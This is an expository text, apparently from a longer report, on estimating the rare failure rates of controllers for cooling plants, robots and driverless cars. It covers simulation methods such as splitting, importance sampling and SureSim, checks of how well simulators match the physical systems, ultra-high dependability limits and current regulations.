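Multilevel splitting keeps the true probabilities and approaches the failure in stages. The plant's engineers could set water temperature levels at 5, 4, 3, 1.5 and 0 °C. Suppose a run has a 10% chance of reaching the first level, and a run that reaches one level has a 10% chance of reaching the next.

The engineers start 1,000 episodes, and about 100 of them get down to 5 °C. They save the simulator's state at each of those moments, start 1,000 new runs from the saved states with fresh random draws, and count how many reach 4 °C. They repeat this until the last level and multiply the five shares:

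p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000

relative variance at one level: (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009
relative error over five levels: √(5 × 0.009) = 21%

This takes 5,000 runs, while plain sampling would need about 2.2 million for the same error. *SCARCE* (2026) explains that the number of runs grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability of failure, so a failure ten times rarer adds only one level.

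The 21% figure assumes that the runs at each level are independent of one another and of the earlier levels. In reality, 1,000 runs start from only about 100 saved states, and by the fifth level many may descend from the same early run. The real error is therefore usually larger. The engineers can measure it by repeating the whole procedure with new seeds and comparing the results.

Repetitions of the procedure can agree well and still miss a failure mode. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, warn that the samples can get trapped in one region when a system can fail in several ways. At the plant, the sticking valve would probably not appear in the first 1,000 runs, and the water temperature beforehand would not lead the procedure towards it.

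### Learning from controllers that fail more often

Splitting needs a measure of how close a run came to failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used only whether each run failed. They tested controllers for a simulated car, which fails if it hits a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which fails if it falls over. With the typical controller, the humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely to learn what caused the falls.

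The team instead trained a network on data from earlier in training, when the controllers still failed often. The network predicts f(x), the probability that a run from starting condition x will fail. To search for a failure, the team drew many starting conditions and ran only the one with the highest prediction. To estimate the failure rate, they drew conditions from the true distribution, kept each with probability √f(x), and weighted the results to correct for this selection. If the predictions were exact, using the square root would minimise the variance of the estimate.

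| Task | Plain sampling | With the predictor | Reported speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one crash of the car | 1,000 episodes | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one fall of the humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the car's crash rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the humanoid's fall rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The search figures are medians over five controllers. The target for the estimates was to fall within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of tests.

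The predictor helps much more with finding a single failure than with estimating the failure rate, because an estimate has to include every important kind of failure. The predictor also relies on the finished controller failing in ways similar to its weaker predecessors. Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside as a safeguard, which at most doubles the computation.

### Crashes that count for a twenty-thousandth

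For automated driving, Feng and colleagues used importance sampling both to find crashes and to estimate their rate. A network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, while the other traffic behaves as it does in recorded driving. Most decisions keep their natural probabilities, so most of the ratios between natural and simulated probability are 1 and their product stays manageable.

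On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of these tests, compared with about one in 6.3 million in natural traffic, so each test crash counted, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash in natural traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, or 2,100 times fewer.

The team checked the result against 234 million episodes of natural traffic. At the reported rate, these contain only about 37 crashes, so even this benchmark is uncertain by about a quarter. When the team collected training data with the same traffic network they were improving, the finished test underestimated the crash rate.

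They then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with simulated traffic. Estimates to within 30% took about 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. The tests varied the traffic and the roads but not, for example, the weather.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) continues this approach. It selects manoeuvres by multiplying how often drivers make them by how likely they are to cause a crash, using a model of a human driver in place of the automated car. The test could therefore miss crashes by the automated car in situations that people handle easily, because it would give those situations low priority.

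### Recent tests on robots

He and colleagues, whose combined controllers appeared earlier, also tested a simulated four-legged robot on uneven ground. They chose the more dangerous bumps and hollows using a network that predicts failures. They estimated failure rates of 3.58 in 10,000 for the original controller and 1.47 in 10,000 for the improved one, from about 120,000 weighted runs per controller. With plain sampling, it would have taken about 280,000 runs to get 100 failures of the original controller.

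The same predictor also selects the training data and determines when the specialist network takes over. If it fails to predict one kind of failure, the robot gets little training in avoiding it and the test rarely samples it, so the estimate could be most favourable where the controller is weakest.

He and colleagues used weighted trials on a physical robot arm too. Unequal weights make a sample less informative, which the effective sample size expresses:

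n(effective) = (Σw)²/Σw²

The 50 trials had an effective sample size of 12.44. The original controller's estimated failure rate was 11.15%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%.

Another option is to keep the original sampling distribution. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) predicts the outcome of each simulation with a classifier that takes little compute to run, then corrects the result for the classifier's known average. The estimate is correct on average even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier saves few runs.

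### Why the tails matter so much

All these methods depend on the simulator's probabilities being correct. If the plant's sensor fails on one day in 200 but the simulator is set to one in 1,000, the true rate of burst pipes from that cause is five times the estimate, and more runs will not reveal the mistake.

The shape of the test distribution matters even more at its extremes. Suppose instead that the pipe bursts whenever the sensor's error exceeds 4.26 standard deviations in one direction. If the errors are normally distributed, the pipe bursts on one day in 100,000. If they follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same mean and standard deviation, it bursts about 135 times as often. If the engineers cut the distribution off at three standard deviations, as in the spacecraft example, it never bursts, even though the average error is the same in all three cases.

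Records may not show which version is right, because even under the t distribution there is a 26% chance that 1,000 days of records contain no error that large.

*Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) analyses this for sums of many random inputs. If very large values are relatively common (a heavy tail), one or a few huge inputs usually push the sum past a high limit, so cutting off the tail can remove almost all the probability of passing it. With light tails, many inputs each contribute a little, and the cut-off matters much less. For heavy tails, resampling the records greatly understated the uncertainty, even with almost 1/p records, which for the burst pipe would be over 270 years of daily data.

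The simulator also has to be accurate in states that the real plant has hardly ever been in. An average depends mainly on ordinary days, which engineers can check against measurements, but few owners would let them freeze a pipe to test the simulator. Searching for failures can make this problem worse, because the search may find errors in the simulator instead. Such errors can cause large uncertainty even in ordinary robot tests. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), one controller's success rate could lie anywhere from 75.8% to 98.5%, depending on how the episodes with faulty contact physics would have ended.

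## How well do results in simulation predict results on the physical system?

Even a perfect estimate of the cooling plant's simulated failure rate could be wrong about the real plant. Suppose the engineers know that the real failure rate exceeds the simulated one by at most Δ:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + Δ

If Δ is one percentage point, the rule of three gives these 95% bounds:

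| Simulated days without a failure | Bound on the simulated rate | Bound on the real rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 1.0003% |

Even after a million clean runs, the bound is still about Δ. To lower it further, the engineers need measurements from the real plant showing that Δ is smaller.

### Where the gap comes from

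At the invented plant, the simulator could be wrong in several ways:

| Source of error | In the simulator | At the real plant |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | valves move smoothly | a valve sticks, then jumps |
| Sensors | errors average out to zero | a sensor on a sunny wall reads high every afternoon |
| Delays | a chiller starts at once | it takes ten minutes |
| Wear | pumps age as the maintenance log predicts | limescale builds up faster |
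| Other actors | nobody touches the controls | a technician overrides a setting |
| Missing events | the power never fails | a power cut stops every chiller |

For robot arms, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* lists lighting, surface textures, contact physics and friction as differences between simulation and the physical system. Once engineers know about a delay or a sensor error, they can include a range of such errors in the test distribution, but they can't sample power cuts if the simulator can't represent them.

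The gap also depends on the controller. If the simulated chillers are more powerful than the real ones, a controller that rarely runs them at full load may do as well on the real plant as in simulation, but one that needs full capacity every hot afternoon may let the building overheat. Training in the same simulator can make this worse, because the controller may learn to rely on capacity that the real chillers lack. A gap measured for one controller is therefore only a rough guide to the gap for another.

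### Four measures of agreement

To check a simulator, researchers usually run several controllers both in simulation and on the physical system, then compare the success rates. For n controllers with simulated success rates xᵢ and real success rates yᵢ, the common measures are:

Pearson correlation: Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)
rank (Spearman) correlation: 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1))
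mean maximum rank violation: (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ|, over the pairs in the wrong order
mean bias: (1/n) · Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)

The Pearson correlation is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, whether or not the simulated and real rates are equal. The rank correlation uses only dᵢ, the difference between a controller's simulated and real rank, so it ignores how far apart the controllers' rates are.

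Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) gives more weight to serious ranking mistakes. For each controller, it takes the largest gap in real performance between that controller and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and averages these gaps across controllers. The metric comes from SIMPLER, a 2024 project that built simulated copies of real robot set-ups and found that results in the two correlated strongly. *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) credits SIMPLER with introducing this way of checking a simulator.

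Three invented simulators show what the measures can miss:

| | Success rates of four controllers | Pearson | Rank | MMRV | Mean bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical system | 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% | | | | |
| Simulator A | 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% | 1 | 1 | 0 | −20 points |
| Simulator B | 70%, 60%, 90%, 80% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Simulator C | 72%, 74%, 76%, 78% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Simulator A ranks the controllers correctly, but every success rate it produces is off by 20 percentage points. It would help engineers choose a controller, but not estimate how often that controller fails. Simulator B's errors average to zero, yet it would lead engineers to pick the second-best controller.

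Simulator C gets a perfect score on all four measures, yet it underestimates the worst controller's failure rate (28% instead of 40%) and overestimates the best one's (22% instead of 10%). A paper should therefore report the success rates alongside any summary.

Success rates can be misleading even when they match between the simulator and the real plant, because the controller might fail on cool days in simulation and on hot days at the plant.

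### Recent comparisons with real robots

In *DREAM*, Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026) built a simulated copy of a robot's workspace from a short video. They trained three types of robot model on human demonstrations and ran the same networks in the copy and on the real arm, with matching object positions and the same definition of success. One task was to put a block into a bowl, and the other was to put a banana and a peach onto a plate. Each model had 15 trials per task. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.98 for the block and 0.99 for the fruit, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) was zero for both.

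Simulated success was nevertheless 7 to 14 percentage points lower than physical success in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, the model did so badly that both rates were near zero. One trial in 15 is 6.7 points, so each gap amounts to only a trial or two. But since all five gaps are in the same direction, the simulator probably underestimates physical success.

Some newer simulators use neural networks instead of equations of physics to predict the next camera image from earlier images and the robot's actions. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained such networks on about 600 recorded episodes per task. They compared four types of controller, at several stages of training, on four tasks that included routing a rope through clips and sweeping a pile into a tray. Each controller started from the same 20 arrangements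 in the simulator and on the real robot.

Simulated and real scores correlated strongly, but on three of the four tasks the simulated scores tended to be slightly too high, the opposite of the error in *DREAM*. The 20 arrangements came from the range on which the simulator had been trained, which probably made its predictions more accurate.

Surgery is an obvious use for learned simulators because soft tissue is hard to describe with equations. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) tested robot models on four tasks with a practice suture pad, such as picking up a needle and tying a knot, with ten real trials per model on each task. They then started the simulator from the first image of each real trial, ran it three times with different seeds, and used another network to judge from the video whether each attempt succeeded.

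They also report a strong correlation, but the simulated success rate now includes the errors of two networks, one that predicts the video and one that evaluates it. Preliminary tests suggest that the simulator's training data should include failed attempts. That seems plausible, since a network trained only on successes may not predict failures well.

### Three simulators, one robot

A study from June 2026 compares several simulators with the same robot. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) covers five robot models and nine tabletop tasks. The team changed the scene's appearance, the layout (as Ide and colleagues did when they moved the target object), the wording of the instruction or the object itself. They ran 20 simulated and 5 real episodes for each model, task and type of change, or 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real episodes in total.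 Averaged over the types of change, the results were:

| Simulator | Pearson | Rank | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.700 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER (no new objects) | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.128 |

SIMPLER's earlier success involved other robots and older models, so its low figures do not contradict that success, but they suggest that good agreement in one setting may not carry over to another. Agreement also varied within a simulator. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five models matched the real robot's exactly when the wording changed, but the rank correlation was zero when the scene's appearance changed.

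The team also checked whether the models had the same weaknesses in simulation as in reality. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects reduced success the most, followed by changes in layout. The order was the same in REALM, but in VLA-Arena layout changes reduced success the most.

Briefly training the models on demonstrations from REALM raised the average rank correlation from 0.700 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the models' weak points in simulation matched the real ones less well than with no extra training, which the team attributes mainly to overfitting. The drawback for reliability claims is that the extra training changes the network, so the engineers would be testing a modified copy of the controller they plan to install.

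### How much does a high correlation prove?

Three points often lie close to a straight line by chance. If simulated and real success rates were unrelated and normally distributed, three controllers would give a correlation of at least 0.98 about 6% of the time. A random ranking of three controllers is correct one time in six. Sato and colleagues found good agreement on both tasks, which makes luck less likely, but both tasks used the same three types of model and the same workspace.

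Five controllers is also a small sample. A random ranking of five has a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with their ranking on the physical system 12% of the time. For a Pearson correlation of 0.79 over five controllers, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to almost 1.

The correlation between simulated and real success rates also depends on which controllers are tested. If a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation will be about 0.97 when the controllers' real success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, but only about 0.51 when that spread is 3 points. Sato and colleagues added one type of model to cover a wider range of performance, and Wang and colleagues included partly trained networks. Such tests show whether a simulator can be used to separate good controllers from bad ones, but a plant's engineers usually have to choose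 between several good ones.

Pooling different tasks can also raise the correlation. Xiao and colleagues compared four methods of training robots using videos of people. Across four tasks, the 16 pairs of simulated and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.89 and a rank correlation of 0.85. Average simulated success ranged from 13% for pushing a toy donut onto a peg to 65% for putting a mug on a plate. Differences between tasks account for nearly three-quarters of the variance in the simulated rates, so a simulator could get a high pooled correlation largely by reproducing the differences in difficulty between tasks.

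Xiao and colleagues therefore also calculated MMRV within each task. It was zero for the mug task and 0.171 for stacking bowls, where small errors in shape and contact matter more. They trained separate networks for the simulator and the real robot, so their results support using the simulator to choose a training method but do not show how one network's success rate changes when engineers move it from the simulator to the robot.

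### When the simulator itself changes

Updating a simulator's software can change the gap between simulated and physical results. In *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, a meta-analysis of robot benchmarks, Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of moving LIBERO from version 3.3.2 of its physics engine, MuJoCo, to version 3.8.1. The update changed the starting scene of one task, and on that task π0's successes rose from 11 to 37 out of 50, while those of a related model, π0-FAST, rose from 19 to 47. Where the starting scene stayed the same, π0's success rate was nearly identical on both versions (69.7% and 70.0%).

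The models were the same before and after the update, and the comparison doesn't show which version is closer to a real robot. A benchmark average could easily hide such a change. LIBERO has 40 tasks, so a rise of 52 points on one of them adds only 1.3 points to the overall score.

Image rendering can also affect success rates. On a task from another benchmark, one model succeeded on 15, 10 or 12 of the same 20 seeds, depending on which software, if any, removed noise from the simulated camera images. Yang and colleagues also list three success rates for the model GR00T N1.5 on the same group of tasks: 54.2% in their own measurement, 61.9% in another team's, and 67.8% as reported by the model's developer, NVIDIA.

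The cooling plant's engineers should therefore record the simulator's version and settings with every result. After an update, they should rerun a fixed set of old seeds and compare the results case by case. If the result for a case has changed, earlier comparisons with the real plant no longer apply to that case.

### SureSim: correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* presents SureSim, a method that combines both kinds of evidence. The evaluators draw many sets of conditions from the test distribution and simulate all of them. They choose a few at random and also run the controller under those conditions on the physical system. Each of these gives a pair, consisting of a real score Y and a simulated score f. In its simplest form, the estimate is

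mean of the simulated scores + mean of (Y − f) over the pairs

The second term corrects the simulator's average error, so the estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor. A poor simulator does make the estimate less precise.

Suppose the invented plant's daily success score is the share of rooms that stay comfortable all day. Over 10,000 simulated days, the score averages 0.90. The engineers also run the real plant on 50 days chosen at random over the year, and simulate each of those days with its recorded weather. The real scores are on average 0.08 lower than the simulated scores for the same days, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3.

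estimate: 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82
95% margin: 1.96 × 0.3/√50 = 0.08

The result is 0.82 ± 0.08. Nearly all of the margin comes from the 50 pairs, so running a million simulated days would not noticeably reduce it. If the real scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, the engineers would need 68 real days to reach the same precision without a simulator. The simulator therefore saves them 18 real days, about a quarter.

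The savings on a real robot arm were similar. The SureSim tests used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, with each interval calculated from 60 pairs plus up to 2,100 extra simulations. The method saved over 25% of the hardware trials for a controller trained on a single object, and over 20% for π0. Unlike the interval in the plant example, these intervals have guaranteed coverage even for small samples.

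### Why the saving is no larger

The precision depends on how much the differences between real and simulated scores vary. As with two controllers on shared seeds, the differences vary less if the paired scores are more closely correlated. Here the correlation ρ is between one controller's real and simulated scores under the same conditions. If real and simulated scores vary equally, the simulator helps only when ρ is above 0.5. The robot experiments had these variances:

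| Controller and test | ρ | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-object controller | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

With unlimited simulation and a large number of pairs, the possible savings for the first two rows would be about 48% and 35%. The guarantee for small samples reduces these savings because it has to allow for differences anywhere from −1 to 1, twice the range of the scores.

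A good simulator can still have a modest ρ, because a real robot may succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same start. To reduce this problem, the team used the same random seed for both runs in each pair and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly shifted positions for each real start.

The extra simulations must also come from the same distribution as the real trials. In the test of π0 with four positions, simulated scores averaged 0.820 for copies of the real objects but 0.772 for the additional objects, which came from an online collection. Part of that gap may be chance, but if the additional objects are harder, the corrected estimate will be too low for the real objects.

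In the third row, π0's average real score was 0.98, and the simulator could not predict the few trials that went wrong. SureSim saved nothing in this case. Many reliability claims concern controllers that rarely fail, so this case is the most relevant to them.

The same difficulty applies to Δ at the cooling plant. Suppose the real plant never overheats on the 50 paired days. The engineers can then be 95% confident that the real plant overheats when the simulated one does not on at most 5.8% of all days, which is an upper bound on Δ. But 50 real days without a failure would give the same 5.8% bound on the real failure rate without a simulator. To lower the bound on Δ to 0.1% in this way, they would need about 3,000 real days, or more than eight years.

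## What can simulation contribute to a claim that a system is safe to deploy?

A failure on 0.1% of days might be acceptable at the invented cooling plant. Some airliner equipment must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), a requirement about 40,000 times stricter. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider this figure reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

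### Three billion hours without a failure

By the zero-failure formula, ruling out a rate above 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), use an even stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. They calculated how long a test of a system that just meets it would run, on average, before the first failure:

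| Copies of the system on test | Average time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate, so a proper test would take even longer. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system.

Repairing faults as they appear is too slow to meet the reliability requirement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the requirement, and the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

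Cars have to meet a much less demanding standard, but showing that they meet it still takes a lot of driving. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), start from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

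Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to support the corresponding claim about injuries. A company can therefore drive enough miles on the road to test that claim before it sells a car, but not enough to test a claim about deaths.

### Can simulators supply the hours?

Computing time is no obstacle for the invented plant. If one processor can simulate a day in one second, 1,000 processors can simulate 3 billion hours in about 35 hours.

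Butler and Finelli considered accelerated testing and concluded that it helps only with slow systems. If a test takes R seconds per input, the system receives K inputs per hour, and it may fail with probability P in a mission of t hours, the average test time before a failure is about

R · K · t / P

If each test input takes 0.1 seconds to process and the allowed probability of failure over ten hours is 10⁻⁹, a controller that reads its sensors ten times a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, while one that reads them once a day needs 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli doubted that a lower input rate would shorten testing much in practice, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input.

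Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very extensive simulated testing is now feasible. They argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test software works correctly and whether the test oracle, the program that judges each result, can be trusted.

A small doubt of this kind can outweigh billions of simulated hours. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out something that makes the real system fail once in a million hours. The expected failure rate is then at least

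0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

This expected failure rate is ten times the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹, even if the system never fails in simulation. More simulation would not change the 1% chance that the simulator has such a gap. To bring the expected rate down to 10⁻⁹, the engineers would have to be at least 99.9% sure that the gap does not exist.

### Can earlier evidence reduce the hours?

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them express this knowledge as a prior probability and update it with the test results.

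Without useful prior knowledge, the Bayesian answer is about as discouraging as the classical one. Littlewood and Strigini show that after t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is 50%. Engineers would therefore have to observe a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more.

A strong prior can make a large difference. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical company that aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor is 90% sure that the company has succeeded, and wants to be 95% sure that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

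A prior of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Miles without a death have to supply the remaining factor of 19/9. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, assumes the least favourable case that fits the assessor's beliefs. Here, a good car only just reaches the company's target ε, and a bad one is only just worse than the human rate p. Each mile without a death then raises the odds by a factor of about e^(p − ε), so

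n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) = 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) = 69 million miles

An assessor who starts out only 10% sure has odds of 1 to 9. Those odds then have to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles, far more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

The advantage of a strong prior can disappear after one death. If one death occurs, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, even with the 90% prior, while the exact bound described earlier requires 1.15 billion.

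Most of the argument therefore rests on where the 90% comes from. One possible source is the company's record. If a development method has succeeded in all of its n previous projects, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at

(n + 1)/(n + 2)

Ten successes would give 92%. But a "success" here means that the product reached the extreme reliability required, which the company could confirm only after a very long period of use.

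Zhao and colleagues suggest another source, a safety subsystem simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. They add that simulated operation without failures could strengthen the prior. This is a reasonable use of simulation if the assessor also allows for the chance that the simulator is wrong.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a claim that no single test could support into smaller ones. For the invented plant, it might contain:

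| Evidence | At the invented plant | What simulation can add |
|---|---|---|
| Design analysis | a thermostat separate from the network can start a spare chiller | whether the chiller starts early enough |
| Simulated runs | failure rates in all ten cases | the main evidence |
| Staged tests, like track tests for cars | engineers stop a pump on purpose | which tests would be most informative |
| Field tests | a summer with an operator on duty | a simulated copy of each real day |
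| Run-time safeguards | the thermostat itself | thousands of trials with artificial faults |
| Monitoring | alarms and logs after the handover | replays of near misses |

Simulation cannot show that the engineers thought of every hazard, that an electrician wired the thermostat correctly, or that 27 °C is the right limit.

The thermostat greatly reduces what the simulated runs have to prove. The upper bound on the plant's simulated failure rate was 0.57% of days. Suppose field tests show that the real rate is at most one percentage point higher, or 1.57%. The limit of 27 °C lies below the temperature that damages equipment, so the thermostat has time to act. If it fails at most once in 10,000 times when needed, the bound on equipment damage is

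1.57% × 1/10,000 = about 1.6 in a million days

The multiplication is valid only if the thermostat is no less reliable on the days when the controller fails. Suppose that on 1% of those days a faulty sensor also gives the thermostat a wrong reading. The damage rate could then be about 1.6 in 10,000 days, 100 times the rate from the multiplication. Searching in simulation for faults that disable both the controller and the thermostat would be more useful here than simulating another million ordinary days.

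Driverless cars can have a similar structure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe a design in which a main program drives, a checker can reject its plans, and a fallback program can take over to reduce the risk.

Testing such a checker requires simulation even when all the data come from real roads. If the checker makes the car brake and no crash follows, nobody can see whether braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened if the car had not braked, which includes guessing how other drivers would have reacted.

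The records also have to count the checker's needless interventions separately from the dangers it misses. Salako and Muhammad show that relying only on the checker's total number of errors can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to be cautious.

### What aviation and nuclear power do

Aviation has not solved the problem of the 3 billion hours. Its software guidance, DO-178, prescribes good practice in development and documentation rather than numerical failure rates, because its writers did not trust the available methods of estimating those rates. Littlewood and Strigini object that a very low failure rate is still necessary, and that good practice does not show that a system has achieved it.

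British nuclear industry guidelines from 1991, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, limited how much safety could depend on software. A safety assessment could never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and plants with stricter requirements also needed separate safety mechanisms. Showing a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible in simulation.

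Adding a second program is less effective than it may seem. Even if separate teams write them, the two programs tend to fail together because some inputs are difficult for both.

IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, recommends statistical testing. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

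### What the rules for driverless cars require

Four recent documents cover simulation in the approval of automated driving. Their status in early December 2026 was:

| Document | Status | Number of runs or confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | adopted in June 2026 | no single performance threshold |
| UN Regulation 185 | adopted by the UN forum in June 2026, not yet in force | few strict pass/fail criteria |
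| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | in force, last amended in March 2026 | none in its articles |
| ISO/PAS 34506:2026 | published on 7 October 2026 | does not cover driving performance |

UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the UN commission's proposal for the Global Technical Regulation, requires virtual, track and real-world tests, a safety case, and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. According to GRVA, both UN documents rely more on these requirements and on the manufacturer's safety management than on strict test methods. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise notes that the draft did not prescribe a single performance metric.

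A UNECE amendment from June 2026 requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. This requirement is more useful than a minimum number of simulated miles, which a manufacturer could reach by repeating easy scenarios.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will enter into force on adoption, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

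The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets binding EU rules for vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs, and in automated valet parking. One of its stated purposes is to provide criteria for judging a manufacturer's validation results, particularly those from virtual toolchains. The manufacturer must document its acceptance criteria, the scenarios it chose and the tools it used.

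The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic applies to this comparison too. A manufacturer is unlikely to have driven enough road miles before approval to compare death rates, so the authority has to rely on the rest of the safety case.

Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* explains that the ISO document covers how to assess a simulator's performance, development and use. The results can support an application under Regulation 185 but do not replace the regulation's own requirements. ISO (2026) does not cover validating individual models, such as a model of a sensor, or evaluating the driving system, so a car can still fail badly in a qualified simulator.

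The four documents thus leave manufacturers a lot of freedom over how many runs to do and how to analyse them. An authority that wants a statistical claim must itself ask for the test distribution, the definition of failure and the confidence level.

### Do billions of simulated miles prove anything?

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, rejects simulated mileage as proof of safety. In 肖's (2026) interview, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, he responds to US companies' claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He argues that such figures mean nothing unless the company relates them to real miles and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration. His more fundamental objection is that driverless cars, unlike conventional software, have no theory of coverage that would show whether the tests include every possible dangerous situation.

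The companies' claim rests on a large enough sample. By the rule of three, 10 billion miles without an accident would put the accident rate below 0.03 per 100 million miles. US drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A result more than 6,000 times better should raise doubts about the simulator or how the miles were chosen.

Random sampling does not require a complete list of dangerous situations, but it misses any that the simulator leaves out. A theory of coverage could reveal such gaps but would not give a failure rate, so a safety case needs both random sampling and a theory of coverage.

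Complete coverage may also be out of reach. Sifakis estimates that driving involves about 15 manoeuvres, which engineers can check one by one, and says that checking their combinations is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres can form 3,375 sequences of three, without counting differences in weather, road or traffic.

Sifakis does not reject simulation altogether. He is chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to cross-check simulated and real tests of passenger pick-up and drop-off.

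Developers mainly defend simulation as a way to find rare events. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the example of a car that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. Waymo says it simulates traffic that reacts to the tested car because traffic in a replayed recording ignores what the car does. It also uses a separate program to check every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

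Like other searches for failures, this helps engineers fix a system but does not give a failure rate. The path checker is itself based on AI, so it is harder to verify than the simple subsystem that Zhao and colleagues have in mind.

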